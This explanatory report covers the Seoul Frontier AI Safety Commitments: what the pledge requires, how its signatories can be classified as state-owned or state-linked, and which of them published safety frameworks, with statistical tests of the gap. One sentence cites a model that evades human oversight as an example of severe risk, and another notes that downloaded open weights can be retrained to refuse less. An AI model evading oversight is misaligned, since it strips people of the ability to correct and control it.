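# Government-owned and state-linked signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

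## What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges about severe risks from the most capable AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen AI developers signed at the time, and four more joined in February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer will assess severe risks from its most capable models and keep those risks within limits.

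The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), announced a deal with "16 AI tech companies". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the pledge as a private-sector document. But one of the sixteen, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), is a research institute that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, not a company in the ordinary sense. Two more signatories, Abu Dhabi's G42 and China's Zhipu AI, have state ties short of full ownership.

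The pledge's wording can include TII because it refers to "organisations", where the press office wrote "companies". The drafters do not seem to have planned for a signatory whose owner is also one of its overseers. They counted governments among the outside parties that would advise the signatories, test their models and receive information too sensitive to publish.

### The eight paragraphs

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes: signatories manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about it with outsiders.

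Five paragraphs of the commitments cover risk management. Under paragraph I, signatories agree to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and test results from outside evaluators or their home governments.

In Paragraph II, the core of the pledge, each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. It also promises to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations it would regard as intolerable. A signatory may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model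 has crossed it. Most developers who went on to write frameworks chose capability thresholds, meaning levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards become due. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

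The commitments do not define "severe risks". On the summit's last day, 27 nations and the EU, but not China, agreed to a separate ministerial statement that gives a sense of what governments had in mind. The law firm Freshfields reports two examples from the statement, a model that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight.

In paragraph III, signatories commit to explaining which safeguards they will use to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the system behaves or protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. Under paragraph IV, a signatory whose model reaches a threshold follows a procedure it wrote in advance, and continues development or deployment only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard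 can achieve that, the signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A developer might draw its line at a model that can walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that its new model can do this, the developer adds safeguards and tests again. It releases the model if it now finds the risk acceptable, and stops if nothing it tries is enough. This is a strong promise, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled it out for praise in the UK government's press release. The developer itself, though, draws the line, runs the tests and judges the result. Outsiders may take part at each stage, but the commitments do not require their agreement before release.

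Under paragraph V, signatories keep investing in their ability to do all this, and draw on emerging standards and science.

Paragraph VI covers accountability. Signatories promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, to assign roles and responsibilities, and to provide enough resources. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness. In paragraph VII, signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the pledge, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the details they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the signatory's adherence to it, so a signatory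 that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

The signatories also affirm existing good practices in the preamble: attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. These are looser than the numbered paragraphs.

TII's case is difficult because paragraphs I, II and VII give a role to the home government, defined as the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters. It is a possible tester, an adviser on thresholds and a recipient of confidential detail. OpenAI's home government, the United States, does not own OpenAI, but TII's is the United Arab Emirates. Strictly, TII belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi and not the federation, but Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the federation's president, so the distinction matters little. TII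 could follow the wording by consulting its home government on thresholds and sending it the sensitive test results, while nobody outside the state learned anything. Private signatories can disclose nearly as little, since most of these clauses are qualified by "as appropriate". State ownership might also help, because an owner can order its institute to keep a promise, while a ministry can only ask a private firm to do so.

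### Which models the pledge covers

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Every reference to a model or system in the commitments means a frontier one only. The text does not specify who decides which models are the most advanced, or by what measure. As the best models improve, a developer that does not improve its own falls out of scope.

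A signatory with weaker models can therefore argue that it owes nothing. This argument has some force for the duties to test and halt models, which apply to particular systems, but less for the duty to publish. The UK government wrote that the signatories "will each publish safety frameworks" if they had not already done so, with no exception for those behind the frontier, and officials would have had little reason to collect signatures from developers whom the promise did not bind. The preamble is ambiguous, however, because signatories undertake to develop "their frontier AI models" responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing a framework. A developer with no frontier models could say it has nothing to demonstrate.

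### Deadline, revision and enforcement

Signatories had to publish by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. That gave the first sixteen a little under nine months.

Because the science was still developing, a signatory's approach to the three outcomes "may evolve" under the commitments, provided the signatory tells the public what has changed and why. A developer that gives this explanation can rewrite its thresholds, and even loosen them, without breaking the pledge.

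The commitments set no legal penalty for companies that break them and give nobody the job of checking compliance. For Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a reporter asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The question was fair because four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, and Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

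Several supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them as a stopgap. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, hoped they would lay the groundwork for domestic regulation. Some of that regulation has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a similar framework. The Seoul signatories promised most of this too, but their commitments are voluntary.

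### The signatories

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, British officials added names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified the new signatories as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Officials recorded no other change to the page, so it is unclear when the four had to publish their safety frameworks, though officials are very unlikely to have intended a three-day deadline.

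| Headquarters | Signed May 2024 | Joined February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

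Some of the signatories were also among the fourteen companies that made the Seoul AI Business Pledge a day after the commitments. In that vaguer pledge, the companies promised to "minimise risks" and, according to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, to help socially vulnerable people through AI.

The British government promoted the agreement mainly on its Chinese and Emirati signatures. The summary at the top of its press release mentioned China and the UAE in the line about not developing or deploying models whose risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated. The opening paragraphs named Zhipu and TII before any American firm and called the agreement a "world-first". The release gave each one's country in brackets but did not mention its owners or investors. This made sense because the government wanted to show that developers in rival countries could accept the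 same rules, but readers would not have guessed that TII, which was presented as a company, was an arm of a government.

The three state-tied signatories also sent statements for the press release. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, wrote more generally of aligning AI with human values. Najwa Aaraj, who runs TII, affirmed trust and safety and in the same sentence described her institute as "committed to open source its large language models". That is in tension with paragraph IV. A developer that releases open weights, model parameters that anyone may download, cannot recall them if it later finds that the model has crossed a threshold, so it has to decide to stop before releasing them. Meta, a private signatory, praised its own open models in the same press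 release, so the problem is not limited to state-owned developers.

Neither of the next two summits renewed or replaced the pledge. In the Paris statement, the participating governments, which included China and the UAE but not the UK or the US, only "note the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley and Seoul (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The declaration that governments issued at New Delhi in February 2026 does not mention Seoul (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Companies made new promises there, but these concerned data on how people use AI and testing in under-represented languages (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

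### Three tests of a signatory

The pledge has no inspector, so anyone checking whether a signatory has kept its word has to rely on public documents. Three tests cover the standards in the pledge.

The publication test is whether a signatory has made a safety framework public. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a running list. The test is close to yes-or-no, but it takes some judgement because a developer may publish a summary of its general AI policies and call that enough. Failing the test doesn't prove that a developer is careless, since it might test its models thoroughly and keep the results private, but it does show that the developer has not done the one thing in the pledge that had a deadline.

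The content test is how much, and how firmly, the published framework commits the signatory to do. METR's comparison offers a starting point. Its researchers looked for nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for tests
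- accountability
- a process for updates

METR came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and is not neutral about their value, but it quotes the passages it relies on, so readers can check its findings. Counting the elements in a framework does not measure how firmly a company has committed to them. Meta's framework says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR credits both companies with capability thresholds, but of these two statements, only Meta's is a commitment the company could break.

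The conduct test is whether the signatory has done what its framework says. It is based on paragraph VI, the promise to adhere, and is the hardest of the three tests to apply. The evidence is mostly what developers choose to release about their own models, and paragraph VII allows them to withhold sensitive information. If a signatory has published no framework, its conduct can be judged only against the wording of the Seoul commitments.

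## What makes a signatory state-owned or state-linked

Comparing state-tied signatories with private ones on these three tests requires a rule for telling them apart. Asking what a government could do to a company's pledge is more useful than asking whether it holds any shares. The answer depends on which of four ties the government has to the company: ownership, state investment, officials in the leadership, or leverage without any holding. A rule based on shares alone would count most of the world's large listed companies as state-tied, because Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns a small part of them. These include Microsoft and Samsung Electronics, yet nobody thinks the Norwegian government decides what Microsoft publishes about dangerous models.

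### The four ties

A signatory is state-owned if a government or a government body owns it. An owner appoints the people who run an organisation, sets their budget and can replace them. A government that owns a signatory can therefore enforce a pledge, but it can just as easily order the signatory to stay silent, and outsiders may never learn of the order.

State investment is a weaker link, and its strength depends on the rights that come with the shares. A holder of 2% of a listed company can do little more than vote and raise objections. Investors in start-ups usually negotiate for more, such as the right to nominate a director, see internal information or get their money back in certain events. A state fund with a director on the board hears about a contested model release in advance and can argue for or against it. A loss-making start-up that expects to ask the same fund for more money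 next year also has reason to listen to the fund, whatever its contractual rights.

A signatory is state-linked if it is not wholly state-owned but a government has influence over it through state investors, officials in its leadership, or both. A serving official who chairs a company or sits on its board can have this influence without any shareholding. The official can hold the company to a promise that their government welcomed at a summit, or excuse it from that promise. When such a company shares sensitive details with its home government, the official could be sending them to their own colleagues.

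Governments also have leverage over companies in which they own no shares, through contracts, licences, export controls and regulation, and this can be as strong as ownership. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), G42 said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because of American concerns about its closeness to Beijing, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that "we cannot work with both sides". The US government also has leverage over Zhipu. In January 2025 it put the company and nine subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules.

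Government leverage does not make a signatory state-linked, because all twenty signatories are subject to it and there would be no private ones left to compare. Leverage also works differently from ownership. A government without a holding has to act from outside, usually through a law, a licence decision or a cancelled contract. The company can contest these actions, and a reporter can often find them.

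### Technology Innovation Institute

Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'* calls TII the "applied research arm" of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council is a government body that Abu Dhabi's ruler created by law in May 2020 and placed under the Executive Council, which governs the emirate (Government of Abu Dhabi, *The Official Gazette*, 2020).

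Under that law, the chairman of the Executive Council appoints the research council's board and its secretary-general, who runs its daily operations. The board approves the research council's plans, budget and organisational structure, then submits each to the Executive Council for approval. The law lists annual government funding first among the research council's sources of income. The research council must report to higher authorities on its achievements, finances and progress every three months, or whenever asked. The Executive Council can also change the research council's functions or attach it to a different body.

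The same few people hold the posts at both levels. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs both the research council's board, which submits the plans, and the Executive Council, which approves them. His father, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince and now its ruler, appointed him chair of the research council's first board in 2020. Sheikh Khaled has since become crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, the offices listed in Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024). The Advanced Technology Research Council's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution to restructure Advanced Technology Research* records that he later restructured the research council's board and remained its chair.

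The law makes the research council a separate legal entity, but this gives it little independence because the government provides its budget and appoints its board. The law does not mention TII, so it does not specify who appoints the institute's chief executive, though the research council probably does.

If Abu Dhabi's government wanted TII to have a safety framework, officials could easily check on progress through the quarterly reports. The government is therefore answerable for whether TII publishes one.

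### G42

G42 is harder to classify because its shareholders are not all publicly known. It started in 2018 under Royal Group, the business group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. In 2020, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, exchanged two companies it owned, the cloud and cybersecurity business Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna, for a stake in G42. It did not disclose the size of the stake, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. The American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021. Microsoft invested in 2024 and is a minority shareholder.

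No published figures show how G42's shares are divided among these holders, and Middle East AI News notes that the company rarely discloses such numbers. Royal Group is also hard to classify, because Sheikh Tahnoon's business interests are formally private but he is a senior member of the emirate's ruling family and holds high office in its government. Someone who counts his holdings as the state's might call G42 state-owned. The more cautious reading is that G42 has one confirmed state shareholder, whose stake is of unknown size.

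G42's leadership makes it state-linked. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* (2025) named seven people at the board's year-end meeting in November 2025. Two of the others have held senior public posts. When Silver Lake invested in G42, it listed Khaldoon Al Mubarak as head of Mubadala and Jassem Al Zaabi as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. The remaining four include Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's Egon Durban, who might well object if a government instruction put their own firms at risk, but their presence does not remove G42's link to the state.

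Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council develops and implements the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Its members include Peng Xiao and Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary-general of TII's parent council. Both kept their seats when the ruler reconstituted the body on 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit closed. Both Emirati signatories thus help write the policy that applies to them.

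G42 and TII's parent also share a director, Al Mubarak. TII and G42 are therefore not independent examples of how a state treats a safety pledge. Differences between them are hard to attribute to different governments, and similarities may only reflect the influence of the same few people.

### Zhipu AI

Zhipu's link to the state is financial. A team with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Its listed name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, but in June 2026 it proposed renaming itself Z.AI. The chairman, Liu Debing, held 20.82% at the listing, according to etnet's *Company Information*, a stock-market data page. None of the nine directors on that page is known to be a serving official.

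Local governments began investing heavily in Zhipu AI in late 2024. In September, Zhang (2024), in *China's Zhipu AI Gets USD2.8 Billion Valuation After Latest Fundraiser*, reported an investment by Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed Beijing investor. In March 2025, Huafa Group, a state conglomerate in the southern city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan. This followed a 1 billion yuan round in which a Hangzhou city fund was a major investor, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. In July, Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reported the Shanghai investment.

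The resulting stakes are smaller than these sums suggest. Each percentage below is the number of shares the fund had bought, as Zhipu disclosed before its listing, divided by the 440 million shares in issue after the listing.

| Fund | Main source of its money | Who controls its manager | Share of Zhipu at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin (about two-thirds) | a private individual | 3.6% |
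| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | Haidian district | 1.9% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | City of Zhuhai | 1.9% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | a private individual | 1.9% |
| Dachen Chuanghong | 49 investors, none with over 30% | Hunan province | 1.9% |

Together these come to about 11%. The true total is higher, because other state-backed funds hold smaller stakes, and China's national social security fund has money in a fund run by the venture firm Legend Capital. Prosperity7, a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company, also bought about 1.1%.

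The third column matters because all five funds are limited partnerships, in which one partner manages the fund and the others mostly supply money. Governments control the managers of funds holding between 5% and 6% of Zhipu. The funds with Tianjin and Shanghai government money are managed by someone other than the government.

Before the listing, investors in Zhipu had the usual extra rights, including rights to information, to nominate directors and to have the company buy back their shares. These had lapsed by the time trading began. State funds now have ordinary votes, and the chairman has nearly twice as many votes as the five funds combined.

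On these figures, Zhipu looks more like a listed company with some state shareholders than like G42. The best argument for calling it state-linked is that it depended on state money. In its last funding round before the listing, completed in May 2025, Zhipu raised 4.38 billion yuan, and the first four funds in the table supplied 2.45 billion of it, more than half. The company had lost about $408 million in 2024 on revenue of about $43 million. It could not easily have ignored investors that large, and they were not buying purely for profit. The Standard described Chinese cities as competing to back AI start-ups in a sector that Beijing considers crucial to its rivalry with the United States. That competition also gave Zhipu some freedom, since if it fell out with Zhuhai it could seek funding from another city, such as Hangzhou.

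The label is weaker still because none of those four funds had bought shares when Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In July 2026 the company sold about $4 billion of new shares, in a deal on which the law firm Linklaters (2026) advised. The sale raised more than three times what Zhipu had raised from all its investors before the listing, and it diluted every stake in the table. "State-linked" fits Zhipu best between late 2024 and the listing. This is the least certain of the three classifications, and Zhipu could reasonably be counted as private.

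### Public money in the private signatories

Public funds have also invested in at least seven signatories that count as private. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, joined a funding round for Mistral in 2024, and PSP Investments, which manages pension money for Canada's federal employees, led a round for Cohere. South Korea's National Pension Service is among the largest shareholders of both Naver and Samsung Electronics.

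Gulf funds invested in the American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025. Both funds and Oman's sovereign fund have also invested in xAI. The five start-ups were all unlisted at the time, so these holdings are known from announcements and press reports, which seldom give their size. The evidence for them is weaker than for the holdings in Zhipu.

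A minority holding does not by itself make a company state-linked, because it does not let the holder choose the management, block a safety framework or stop a release. To do those things, the holder needs a board seat, a veto or a company that urgently needs more funding. In the Gulf cases, the investor is also not the company's home government. If Abu Dhabi wanted to change OpenAI's safety policy, it would have to threaten to withhold future money, as any large customer or lender could.

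The line between passive public shareholding and state influence is open to challenge in South Korea. A pension fund is supposed to vote its shares in the interest of pensioners, but in 2015 the government pressed the National Pension Service to support a merger of two Samsung affiliates, and a court later convicted the health minister of abusing his power. A government with a strong enough interest in a decision can therefore use a holding that is normally passive. However, that intervention involved a crime and concerned a merger, and no similar intervention on AI safety is known at either Korean signatory.

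Mistral comes closer to counting as state-linked. Bpifrance exists partly to support French industry, so its motives are more like Zhuhai's than a pension fund's. But private investors led Mistral's funding rounds, and Bpifrance was one of many participants. If Bpifrance had supplied half the money, Mistral would be classified with Zhipu.

The oddest case is xAI, which had a serving official but no state money. Elon Musk ran the company while working in the US administration as a special government employee from January to May 2025, a period that included the Seoul deadline. Read literally, the definition might make xAI state-linked for those months. But the official has to give the government influence over the company, and Musk was xAI's founder and dominant owner before he took the post. The common worry at the time was about his influence over the government. This report therefore treats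 xAI as private and notes the episode. Former officials on company boards do not count, because a government can no longer instruct or dismiss them.

The table leaves out leverage, which applies to every signatory. It lists MiniMax and 01.AI as "private" by default, because no state shareholder with real influence is known. Chinese city funds have been active in the sector, however, and a closer look at the two companies' share registers could change that classification.

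| Signatory | Government owner | State investment | Serving officials in the leadership | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi, through its research council | government funding of the parent council | yes, on the parent council's board | state-owned |
| G42 | none confirmed | Mubadala, size undisclosed | yes, including the chairman | state-linked |
| Zhipu AI | none | local-government and other state-backed funds, at least 11% at listing | none known | state-linked, arguable |
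| Mistral AI | none | Bpifrance, minority | none known | private, near the line |
| Naver | none | National Pension Service, minority | none known | private |
| Samsung Electronics | none | National Pension Service, minority | none known | private |
| Cohere | none | PSP Investments, minority | none known | private |
| OpenAI | none | MGX, minority | none known | private |
| Anthropic | none | Qatar Investment Authority, minority | none known | private |
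| xAI | none | MGX, Qatari and Omani funds, minority | Musk, January to May 2025 | private |
| Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA | none | small portfolio holdings by public funds | none known | private |
| Inflection AI, Magic | none | none known to give influence | none known | private |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | none | none known to give influence | none known | private by default |

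## Which signatories published a safety framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. G42 is the only state-tied signatory among them. Of the other eight, TII, Zhipu and four private signatories have published nothing. Two more private signatories, IBM and Samsung Electronics, have published something other than a safety framework.

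METR made this count in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, also found twelve frameworks. It scored them between 8% and 34% against risk-management practice in other industries, so publishing a framework does not show that it is good.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR leaves both out of its count of twelve, which seems right because the Seoul commitments concern severe risks from the most capable models. But METR counts Cohere's framework, which covers risks including insecure code and illegal discrimination. These are far from the chemical and biological weapons that ministers had in mind at Seoul. A reader could therefore drop Cohere or add IBM and Samsung, depending on how strictly they apply the standard.

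### How current the count is

METR's count is a year old, and no later count of all twenty signatories is known. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers on safety, has more recent data on seven signatories. Based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, it lists published frameworks for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and none for Mistral or Zhipu (listed as Z.ai).

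No framework from Mistral, Zhipu, TII or MiniMax is known to have appeared since then, though the index does not cover TII or MiniMax. Twelve is therefore the best figure for December 2026. The count is least certain for TII, MiniMax, 01.AI and Inflection, because METR was the last to check them.

| Signatory | Class | Published | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | state-owned | nothing | December 2025 |
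| G42 | state-linked | framework | December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | state-linked, arguable | nothing | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | private | framework | June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | private | framework | December 2025 |
| IBM | private | summary of existing governance | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | private | framework for on-device AI | December 2025 |
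| Mistral AI | private | nothing | June 2026 |
| Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | private | nothing | December 2025 |

### Who met the February 2025 deadline

METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve. An earlier copy of the list has eleven. It does not yet include NVIDIA's framework and marks xAI's as a draft. Ten of those eleven came from the first sixteen signatories, the ones that clearly had to publish by the Paris summit, and the other came from Magic.

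The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results nine days after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the best grade, a B-.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the same tracker as showing that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Those numbers fit METR's list, on which ten of the sixteen firms had published a framework. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Zhipu, therefore probably received the F grades, although the announcement does not name every firm that did.

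"Fully met" is a generous description. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those with the best grades. Its tracker also required more than publication, and marked Meta down because its published framework was incomplete. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion of the texts, but the group and METR appear to agree on which companies had published one.

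Of the state-tied signatories, G42 published a safety framework by the deadline, and TII and Zhipu did not. Neither has published one since, nor has any private signatory that missed the deadline. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in both March and December 2025. The deadline seems to have prompted developers that were willing to publish, and the others had no new date to meet once it passed.

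### The private signatories that published nothing

Mistral is the most important of these because it is still releasing powerful models. On 29 October 2026 it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. Mistral promotes it as the best open-weight model for coding and as a tool for cyber defence. A model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws may also help attackers find them. Cyberattacks are one of the risks that published frameworks most often address.

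According to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral says its Large 4 model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three standard tests, the highest rate of any open model. That rate describes the model as released, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to refuse less. Mistral also warns that the safeguards on its online service do not carry over to copies that customers run themselves. Its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, said that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access", as quoted in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

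The company partly defended itself in July, when the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine. In AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral objected that the ranking penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and can build their own controls. The objection has some merit as a criticism of the ranking, though Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open weights and all scored higher. It is a poor reason not to publish a framework, since Mistral still has to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous, and would explain how in a framework.

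Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the SaferAI researchers note that signatories of the code have to supply frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral also told AFP that it complies with the EU's AI Act. If the AI Office has a framework from Mistral, regulators can hold the company to it, which may be more useful than a vague public document. Mistral would still fail the publication test, because the Seoul commitments were meant to let the public see the framework too.

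MiniMax would have a weak case for arguing that its models are not capable enough for the pledge to apply, because it advertises its M3 model as a rival to the best in the world. When it launched M3 in June 2026, it claimed that the model beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a coding benchmark and came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These are the company's own figures, and one benchmark is not enough to establish whether a model is at the frontier.

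The other two, Inflection and 01.AI, have a better excuse for not publishing a framework. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed, and 01.AI had reportedly given up training the largest models by early 2025. If neither now builds frontier models, the public has lost little by not seeing their frameworks, though both companies could have explained this in a short statement.

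### Whether the gap could be chance

One of the three state-tied signatories published a framework (33%), compared with eleven of the seventeen private ones (65%). The state-tied group is very small, so the gap may mean little.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a gap at least this wide, in the same direction, would arise by chance if publishing had nothing to do with state ties. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, and three of the twenty have state ties. There are 1,140 possible sets of three signatories. In 56 of them none published, and in 336 exactly one did, so the probability is 392 in 1,140, or 34%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation.

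The 34% is the chance that a gap like this would turn up if state ties made no difference, so the count is weak evidence either way. It could hardly have been strong evidence. Even if G42 had not published, leaving eleven publishers, all private, the figure would have been about 7% (84 of 1,140). If TII had published a framework, two of the three state-linked signatories would have done so, against eleven of the other seventeen, and the gap would have disappeared.

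The test also treats the signatories as independent, but TII and G42 share some overseers, so the three cases provide even less information than three independent ones would.

### Other ways to draw the groups

The result depends on which signatories count as having published a framework and which count as state-tied. The last column of the table gives the chance of a gap at least as wide as the observed one, in the same direction, if state ties made no difference to publication.

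| Comparison | Smaller group | Everyone else | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-tied against private | 1 of 3 | 11 of 17 | 34% |
| The same, with IBM and Samsung as publishers | 1 of 3 | 13 of 17 | 20% |
| The same, without Cohere as a publisher | 1 of 3 | 10 of 17 | 42% |
| The same, first sixteen signatories only | 1 of 3 | 9 of 13 | 30% |
| The same, with Zhipu as private | 1 of 2 | 11 of 18 | 65% |
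| Chinese against all others | 0 of 3 | 12 of 17 | 5% |
| Non-American against American | 3 of 9 | 9 of 11 | 4% |

None of the first five rows is close to 5%. Zhipu's classification matters most and is also the least certain of the three. If Zhipu is counted as private, the state-tied group contains only the two Emirati signatories, one of which published a framework.

A signatory's country predicts whether it published a framework better than its ownership does. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. State investment cannot easily explain this, because MiniMax and 01.AI have no known state shareholder with real influence. A more likely reason is that Chinese developers look to their own regulators rather than to a pledge launched by the UK and South Korea. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to China's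 regulatory environment. It also found no published framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the commitments, suggesting that the pattern extends beyond the three signatories.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the idea of grouping by country came from noticing which signatories had no framework. The 4% figure for the American comparison in the last row has the same problem. Grouping by release policy might also produce a low percentage, since at least four of the six signatories without a framework release open weights, although Meta was releasing open weights when it published its framework. Someone who tried ten unrelated groupings on data with no real pattern would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one below 5%. A fair test of the Chinese pattern would need developers not on this list, such as the signatories of a later pledge.

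## Technology Innovation Institute and the duty to publish

TII has the clearest state tie of any signatory, and it has published no safety framework. When it signed the Seoul commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told the UK government that developers must "keep trustworthiness and safety at the core of the technology's development". She did not mention a framework, a threshold or the possibility of holding back a model. Little follows from that omission, because Inflection made a more specific statement and has not published a framework either. Reid Hoffman, an Inflection co-founder, said that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the Paris summit.

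### What TII has published since signing

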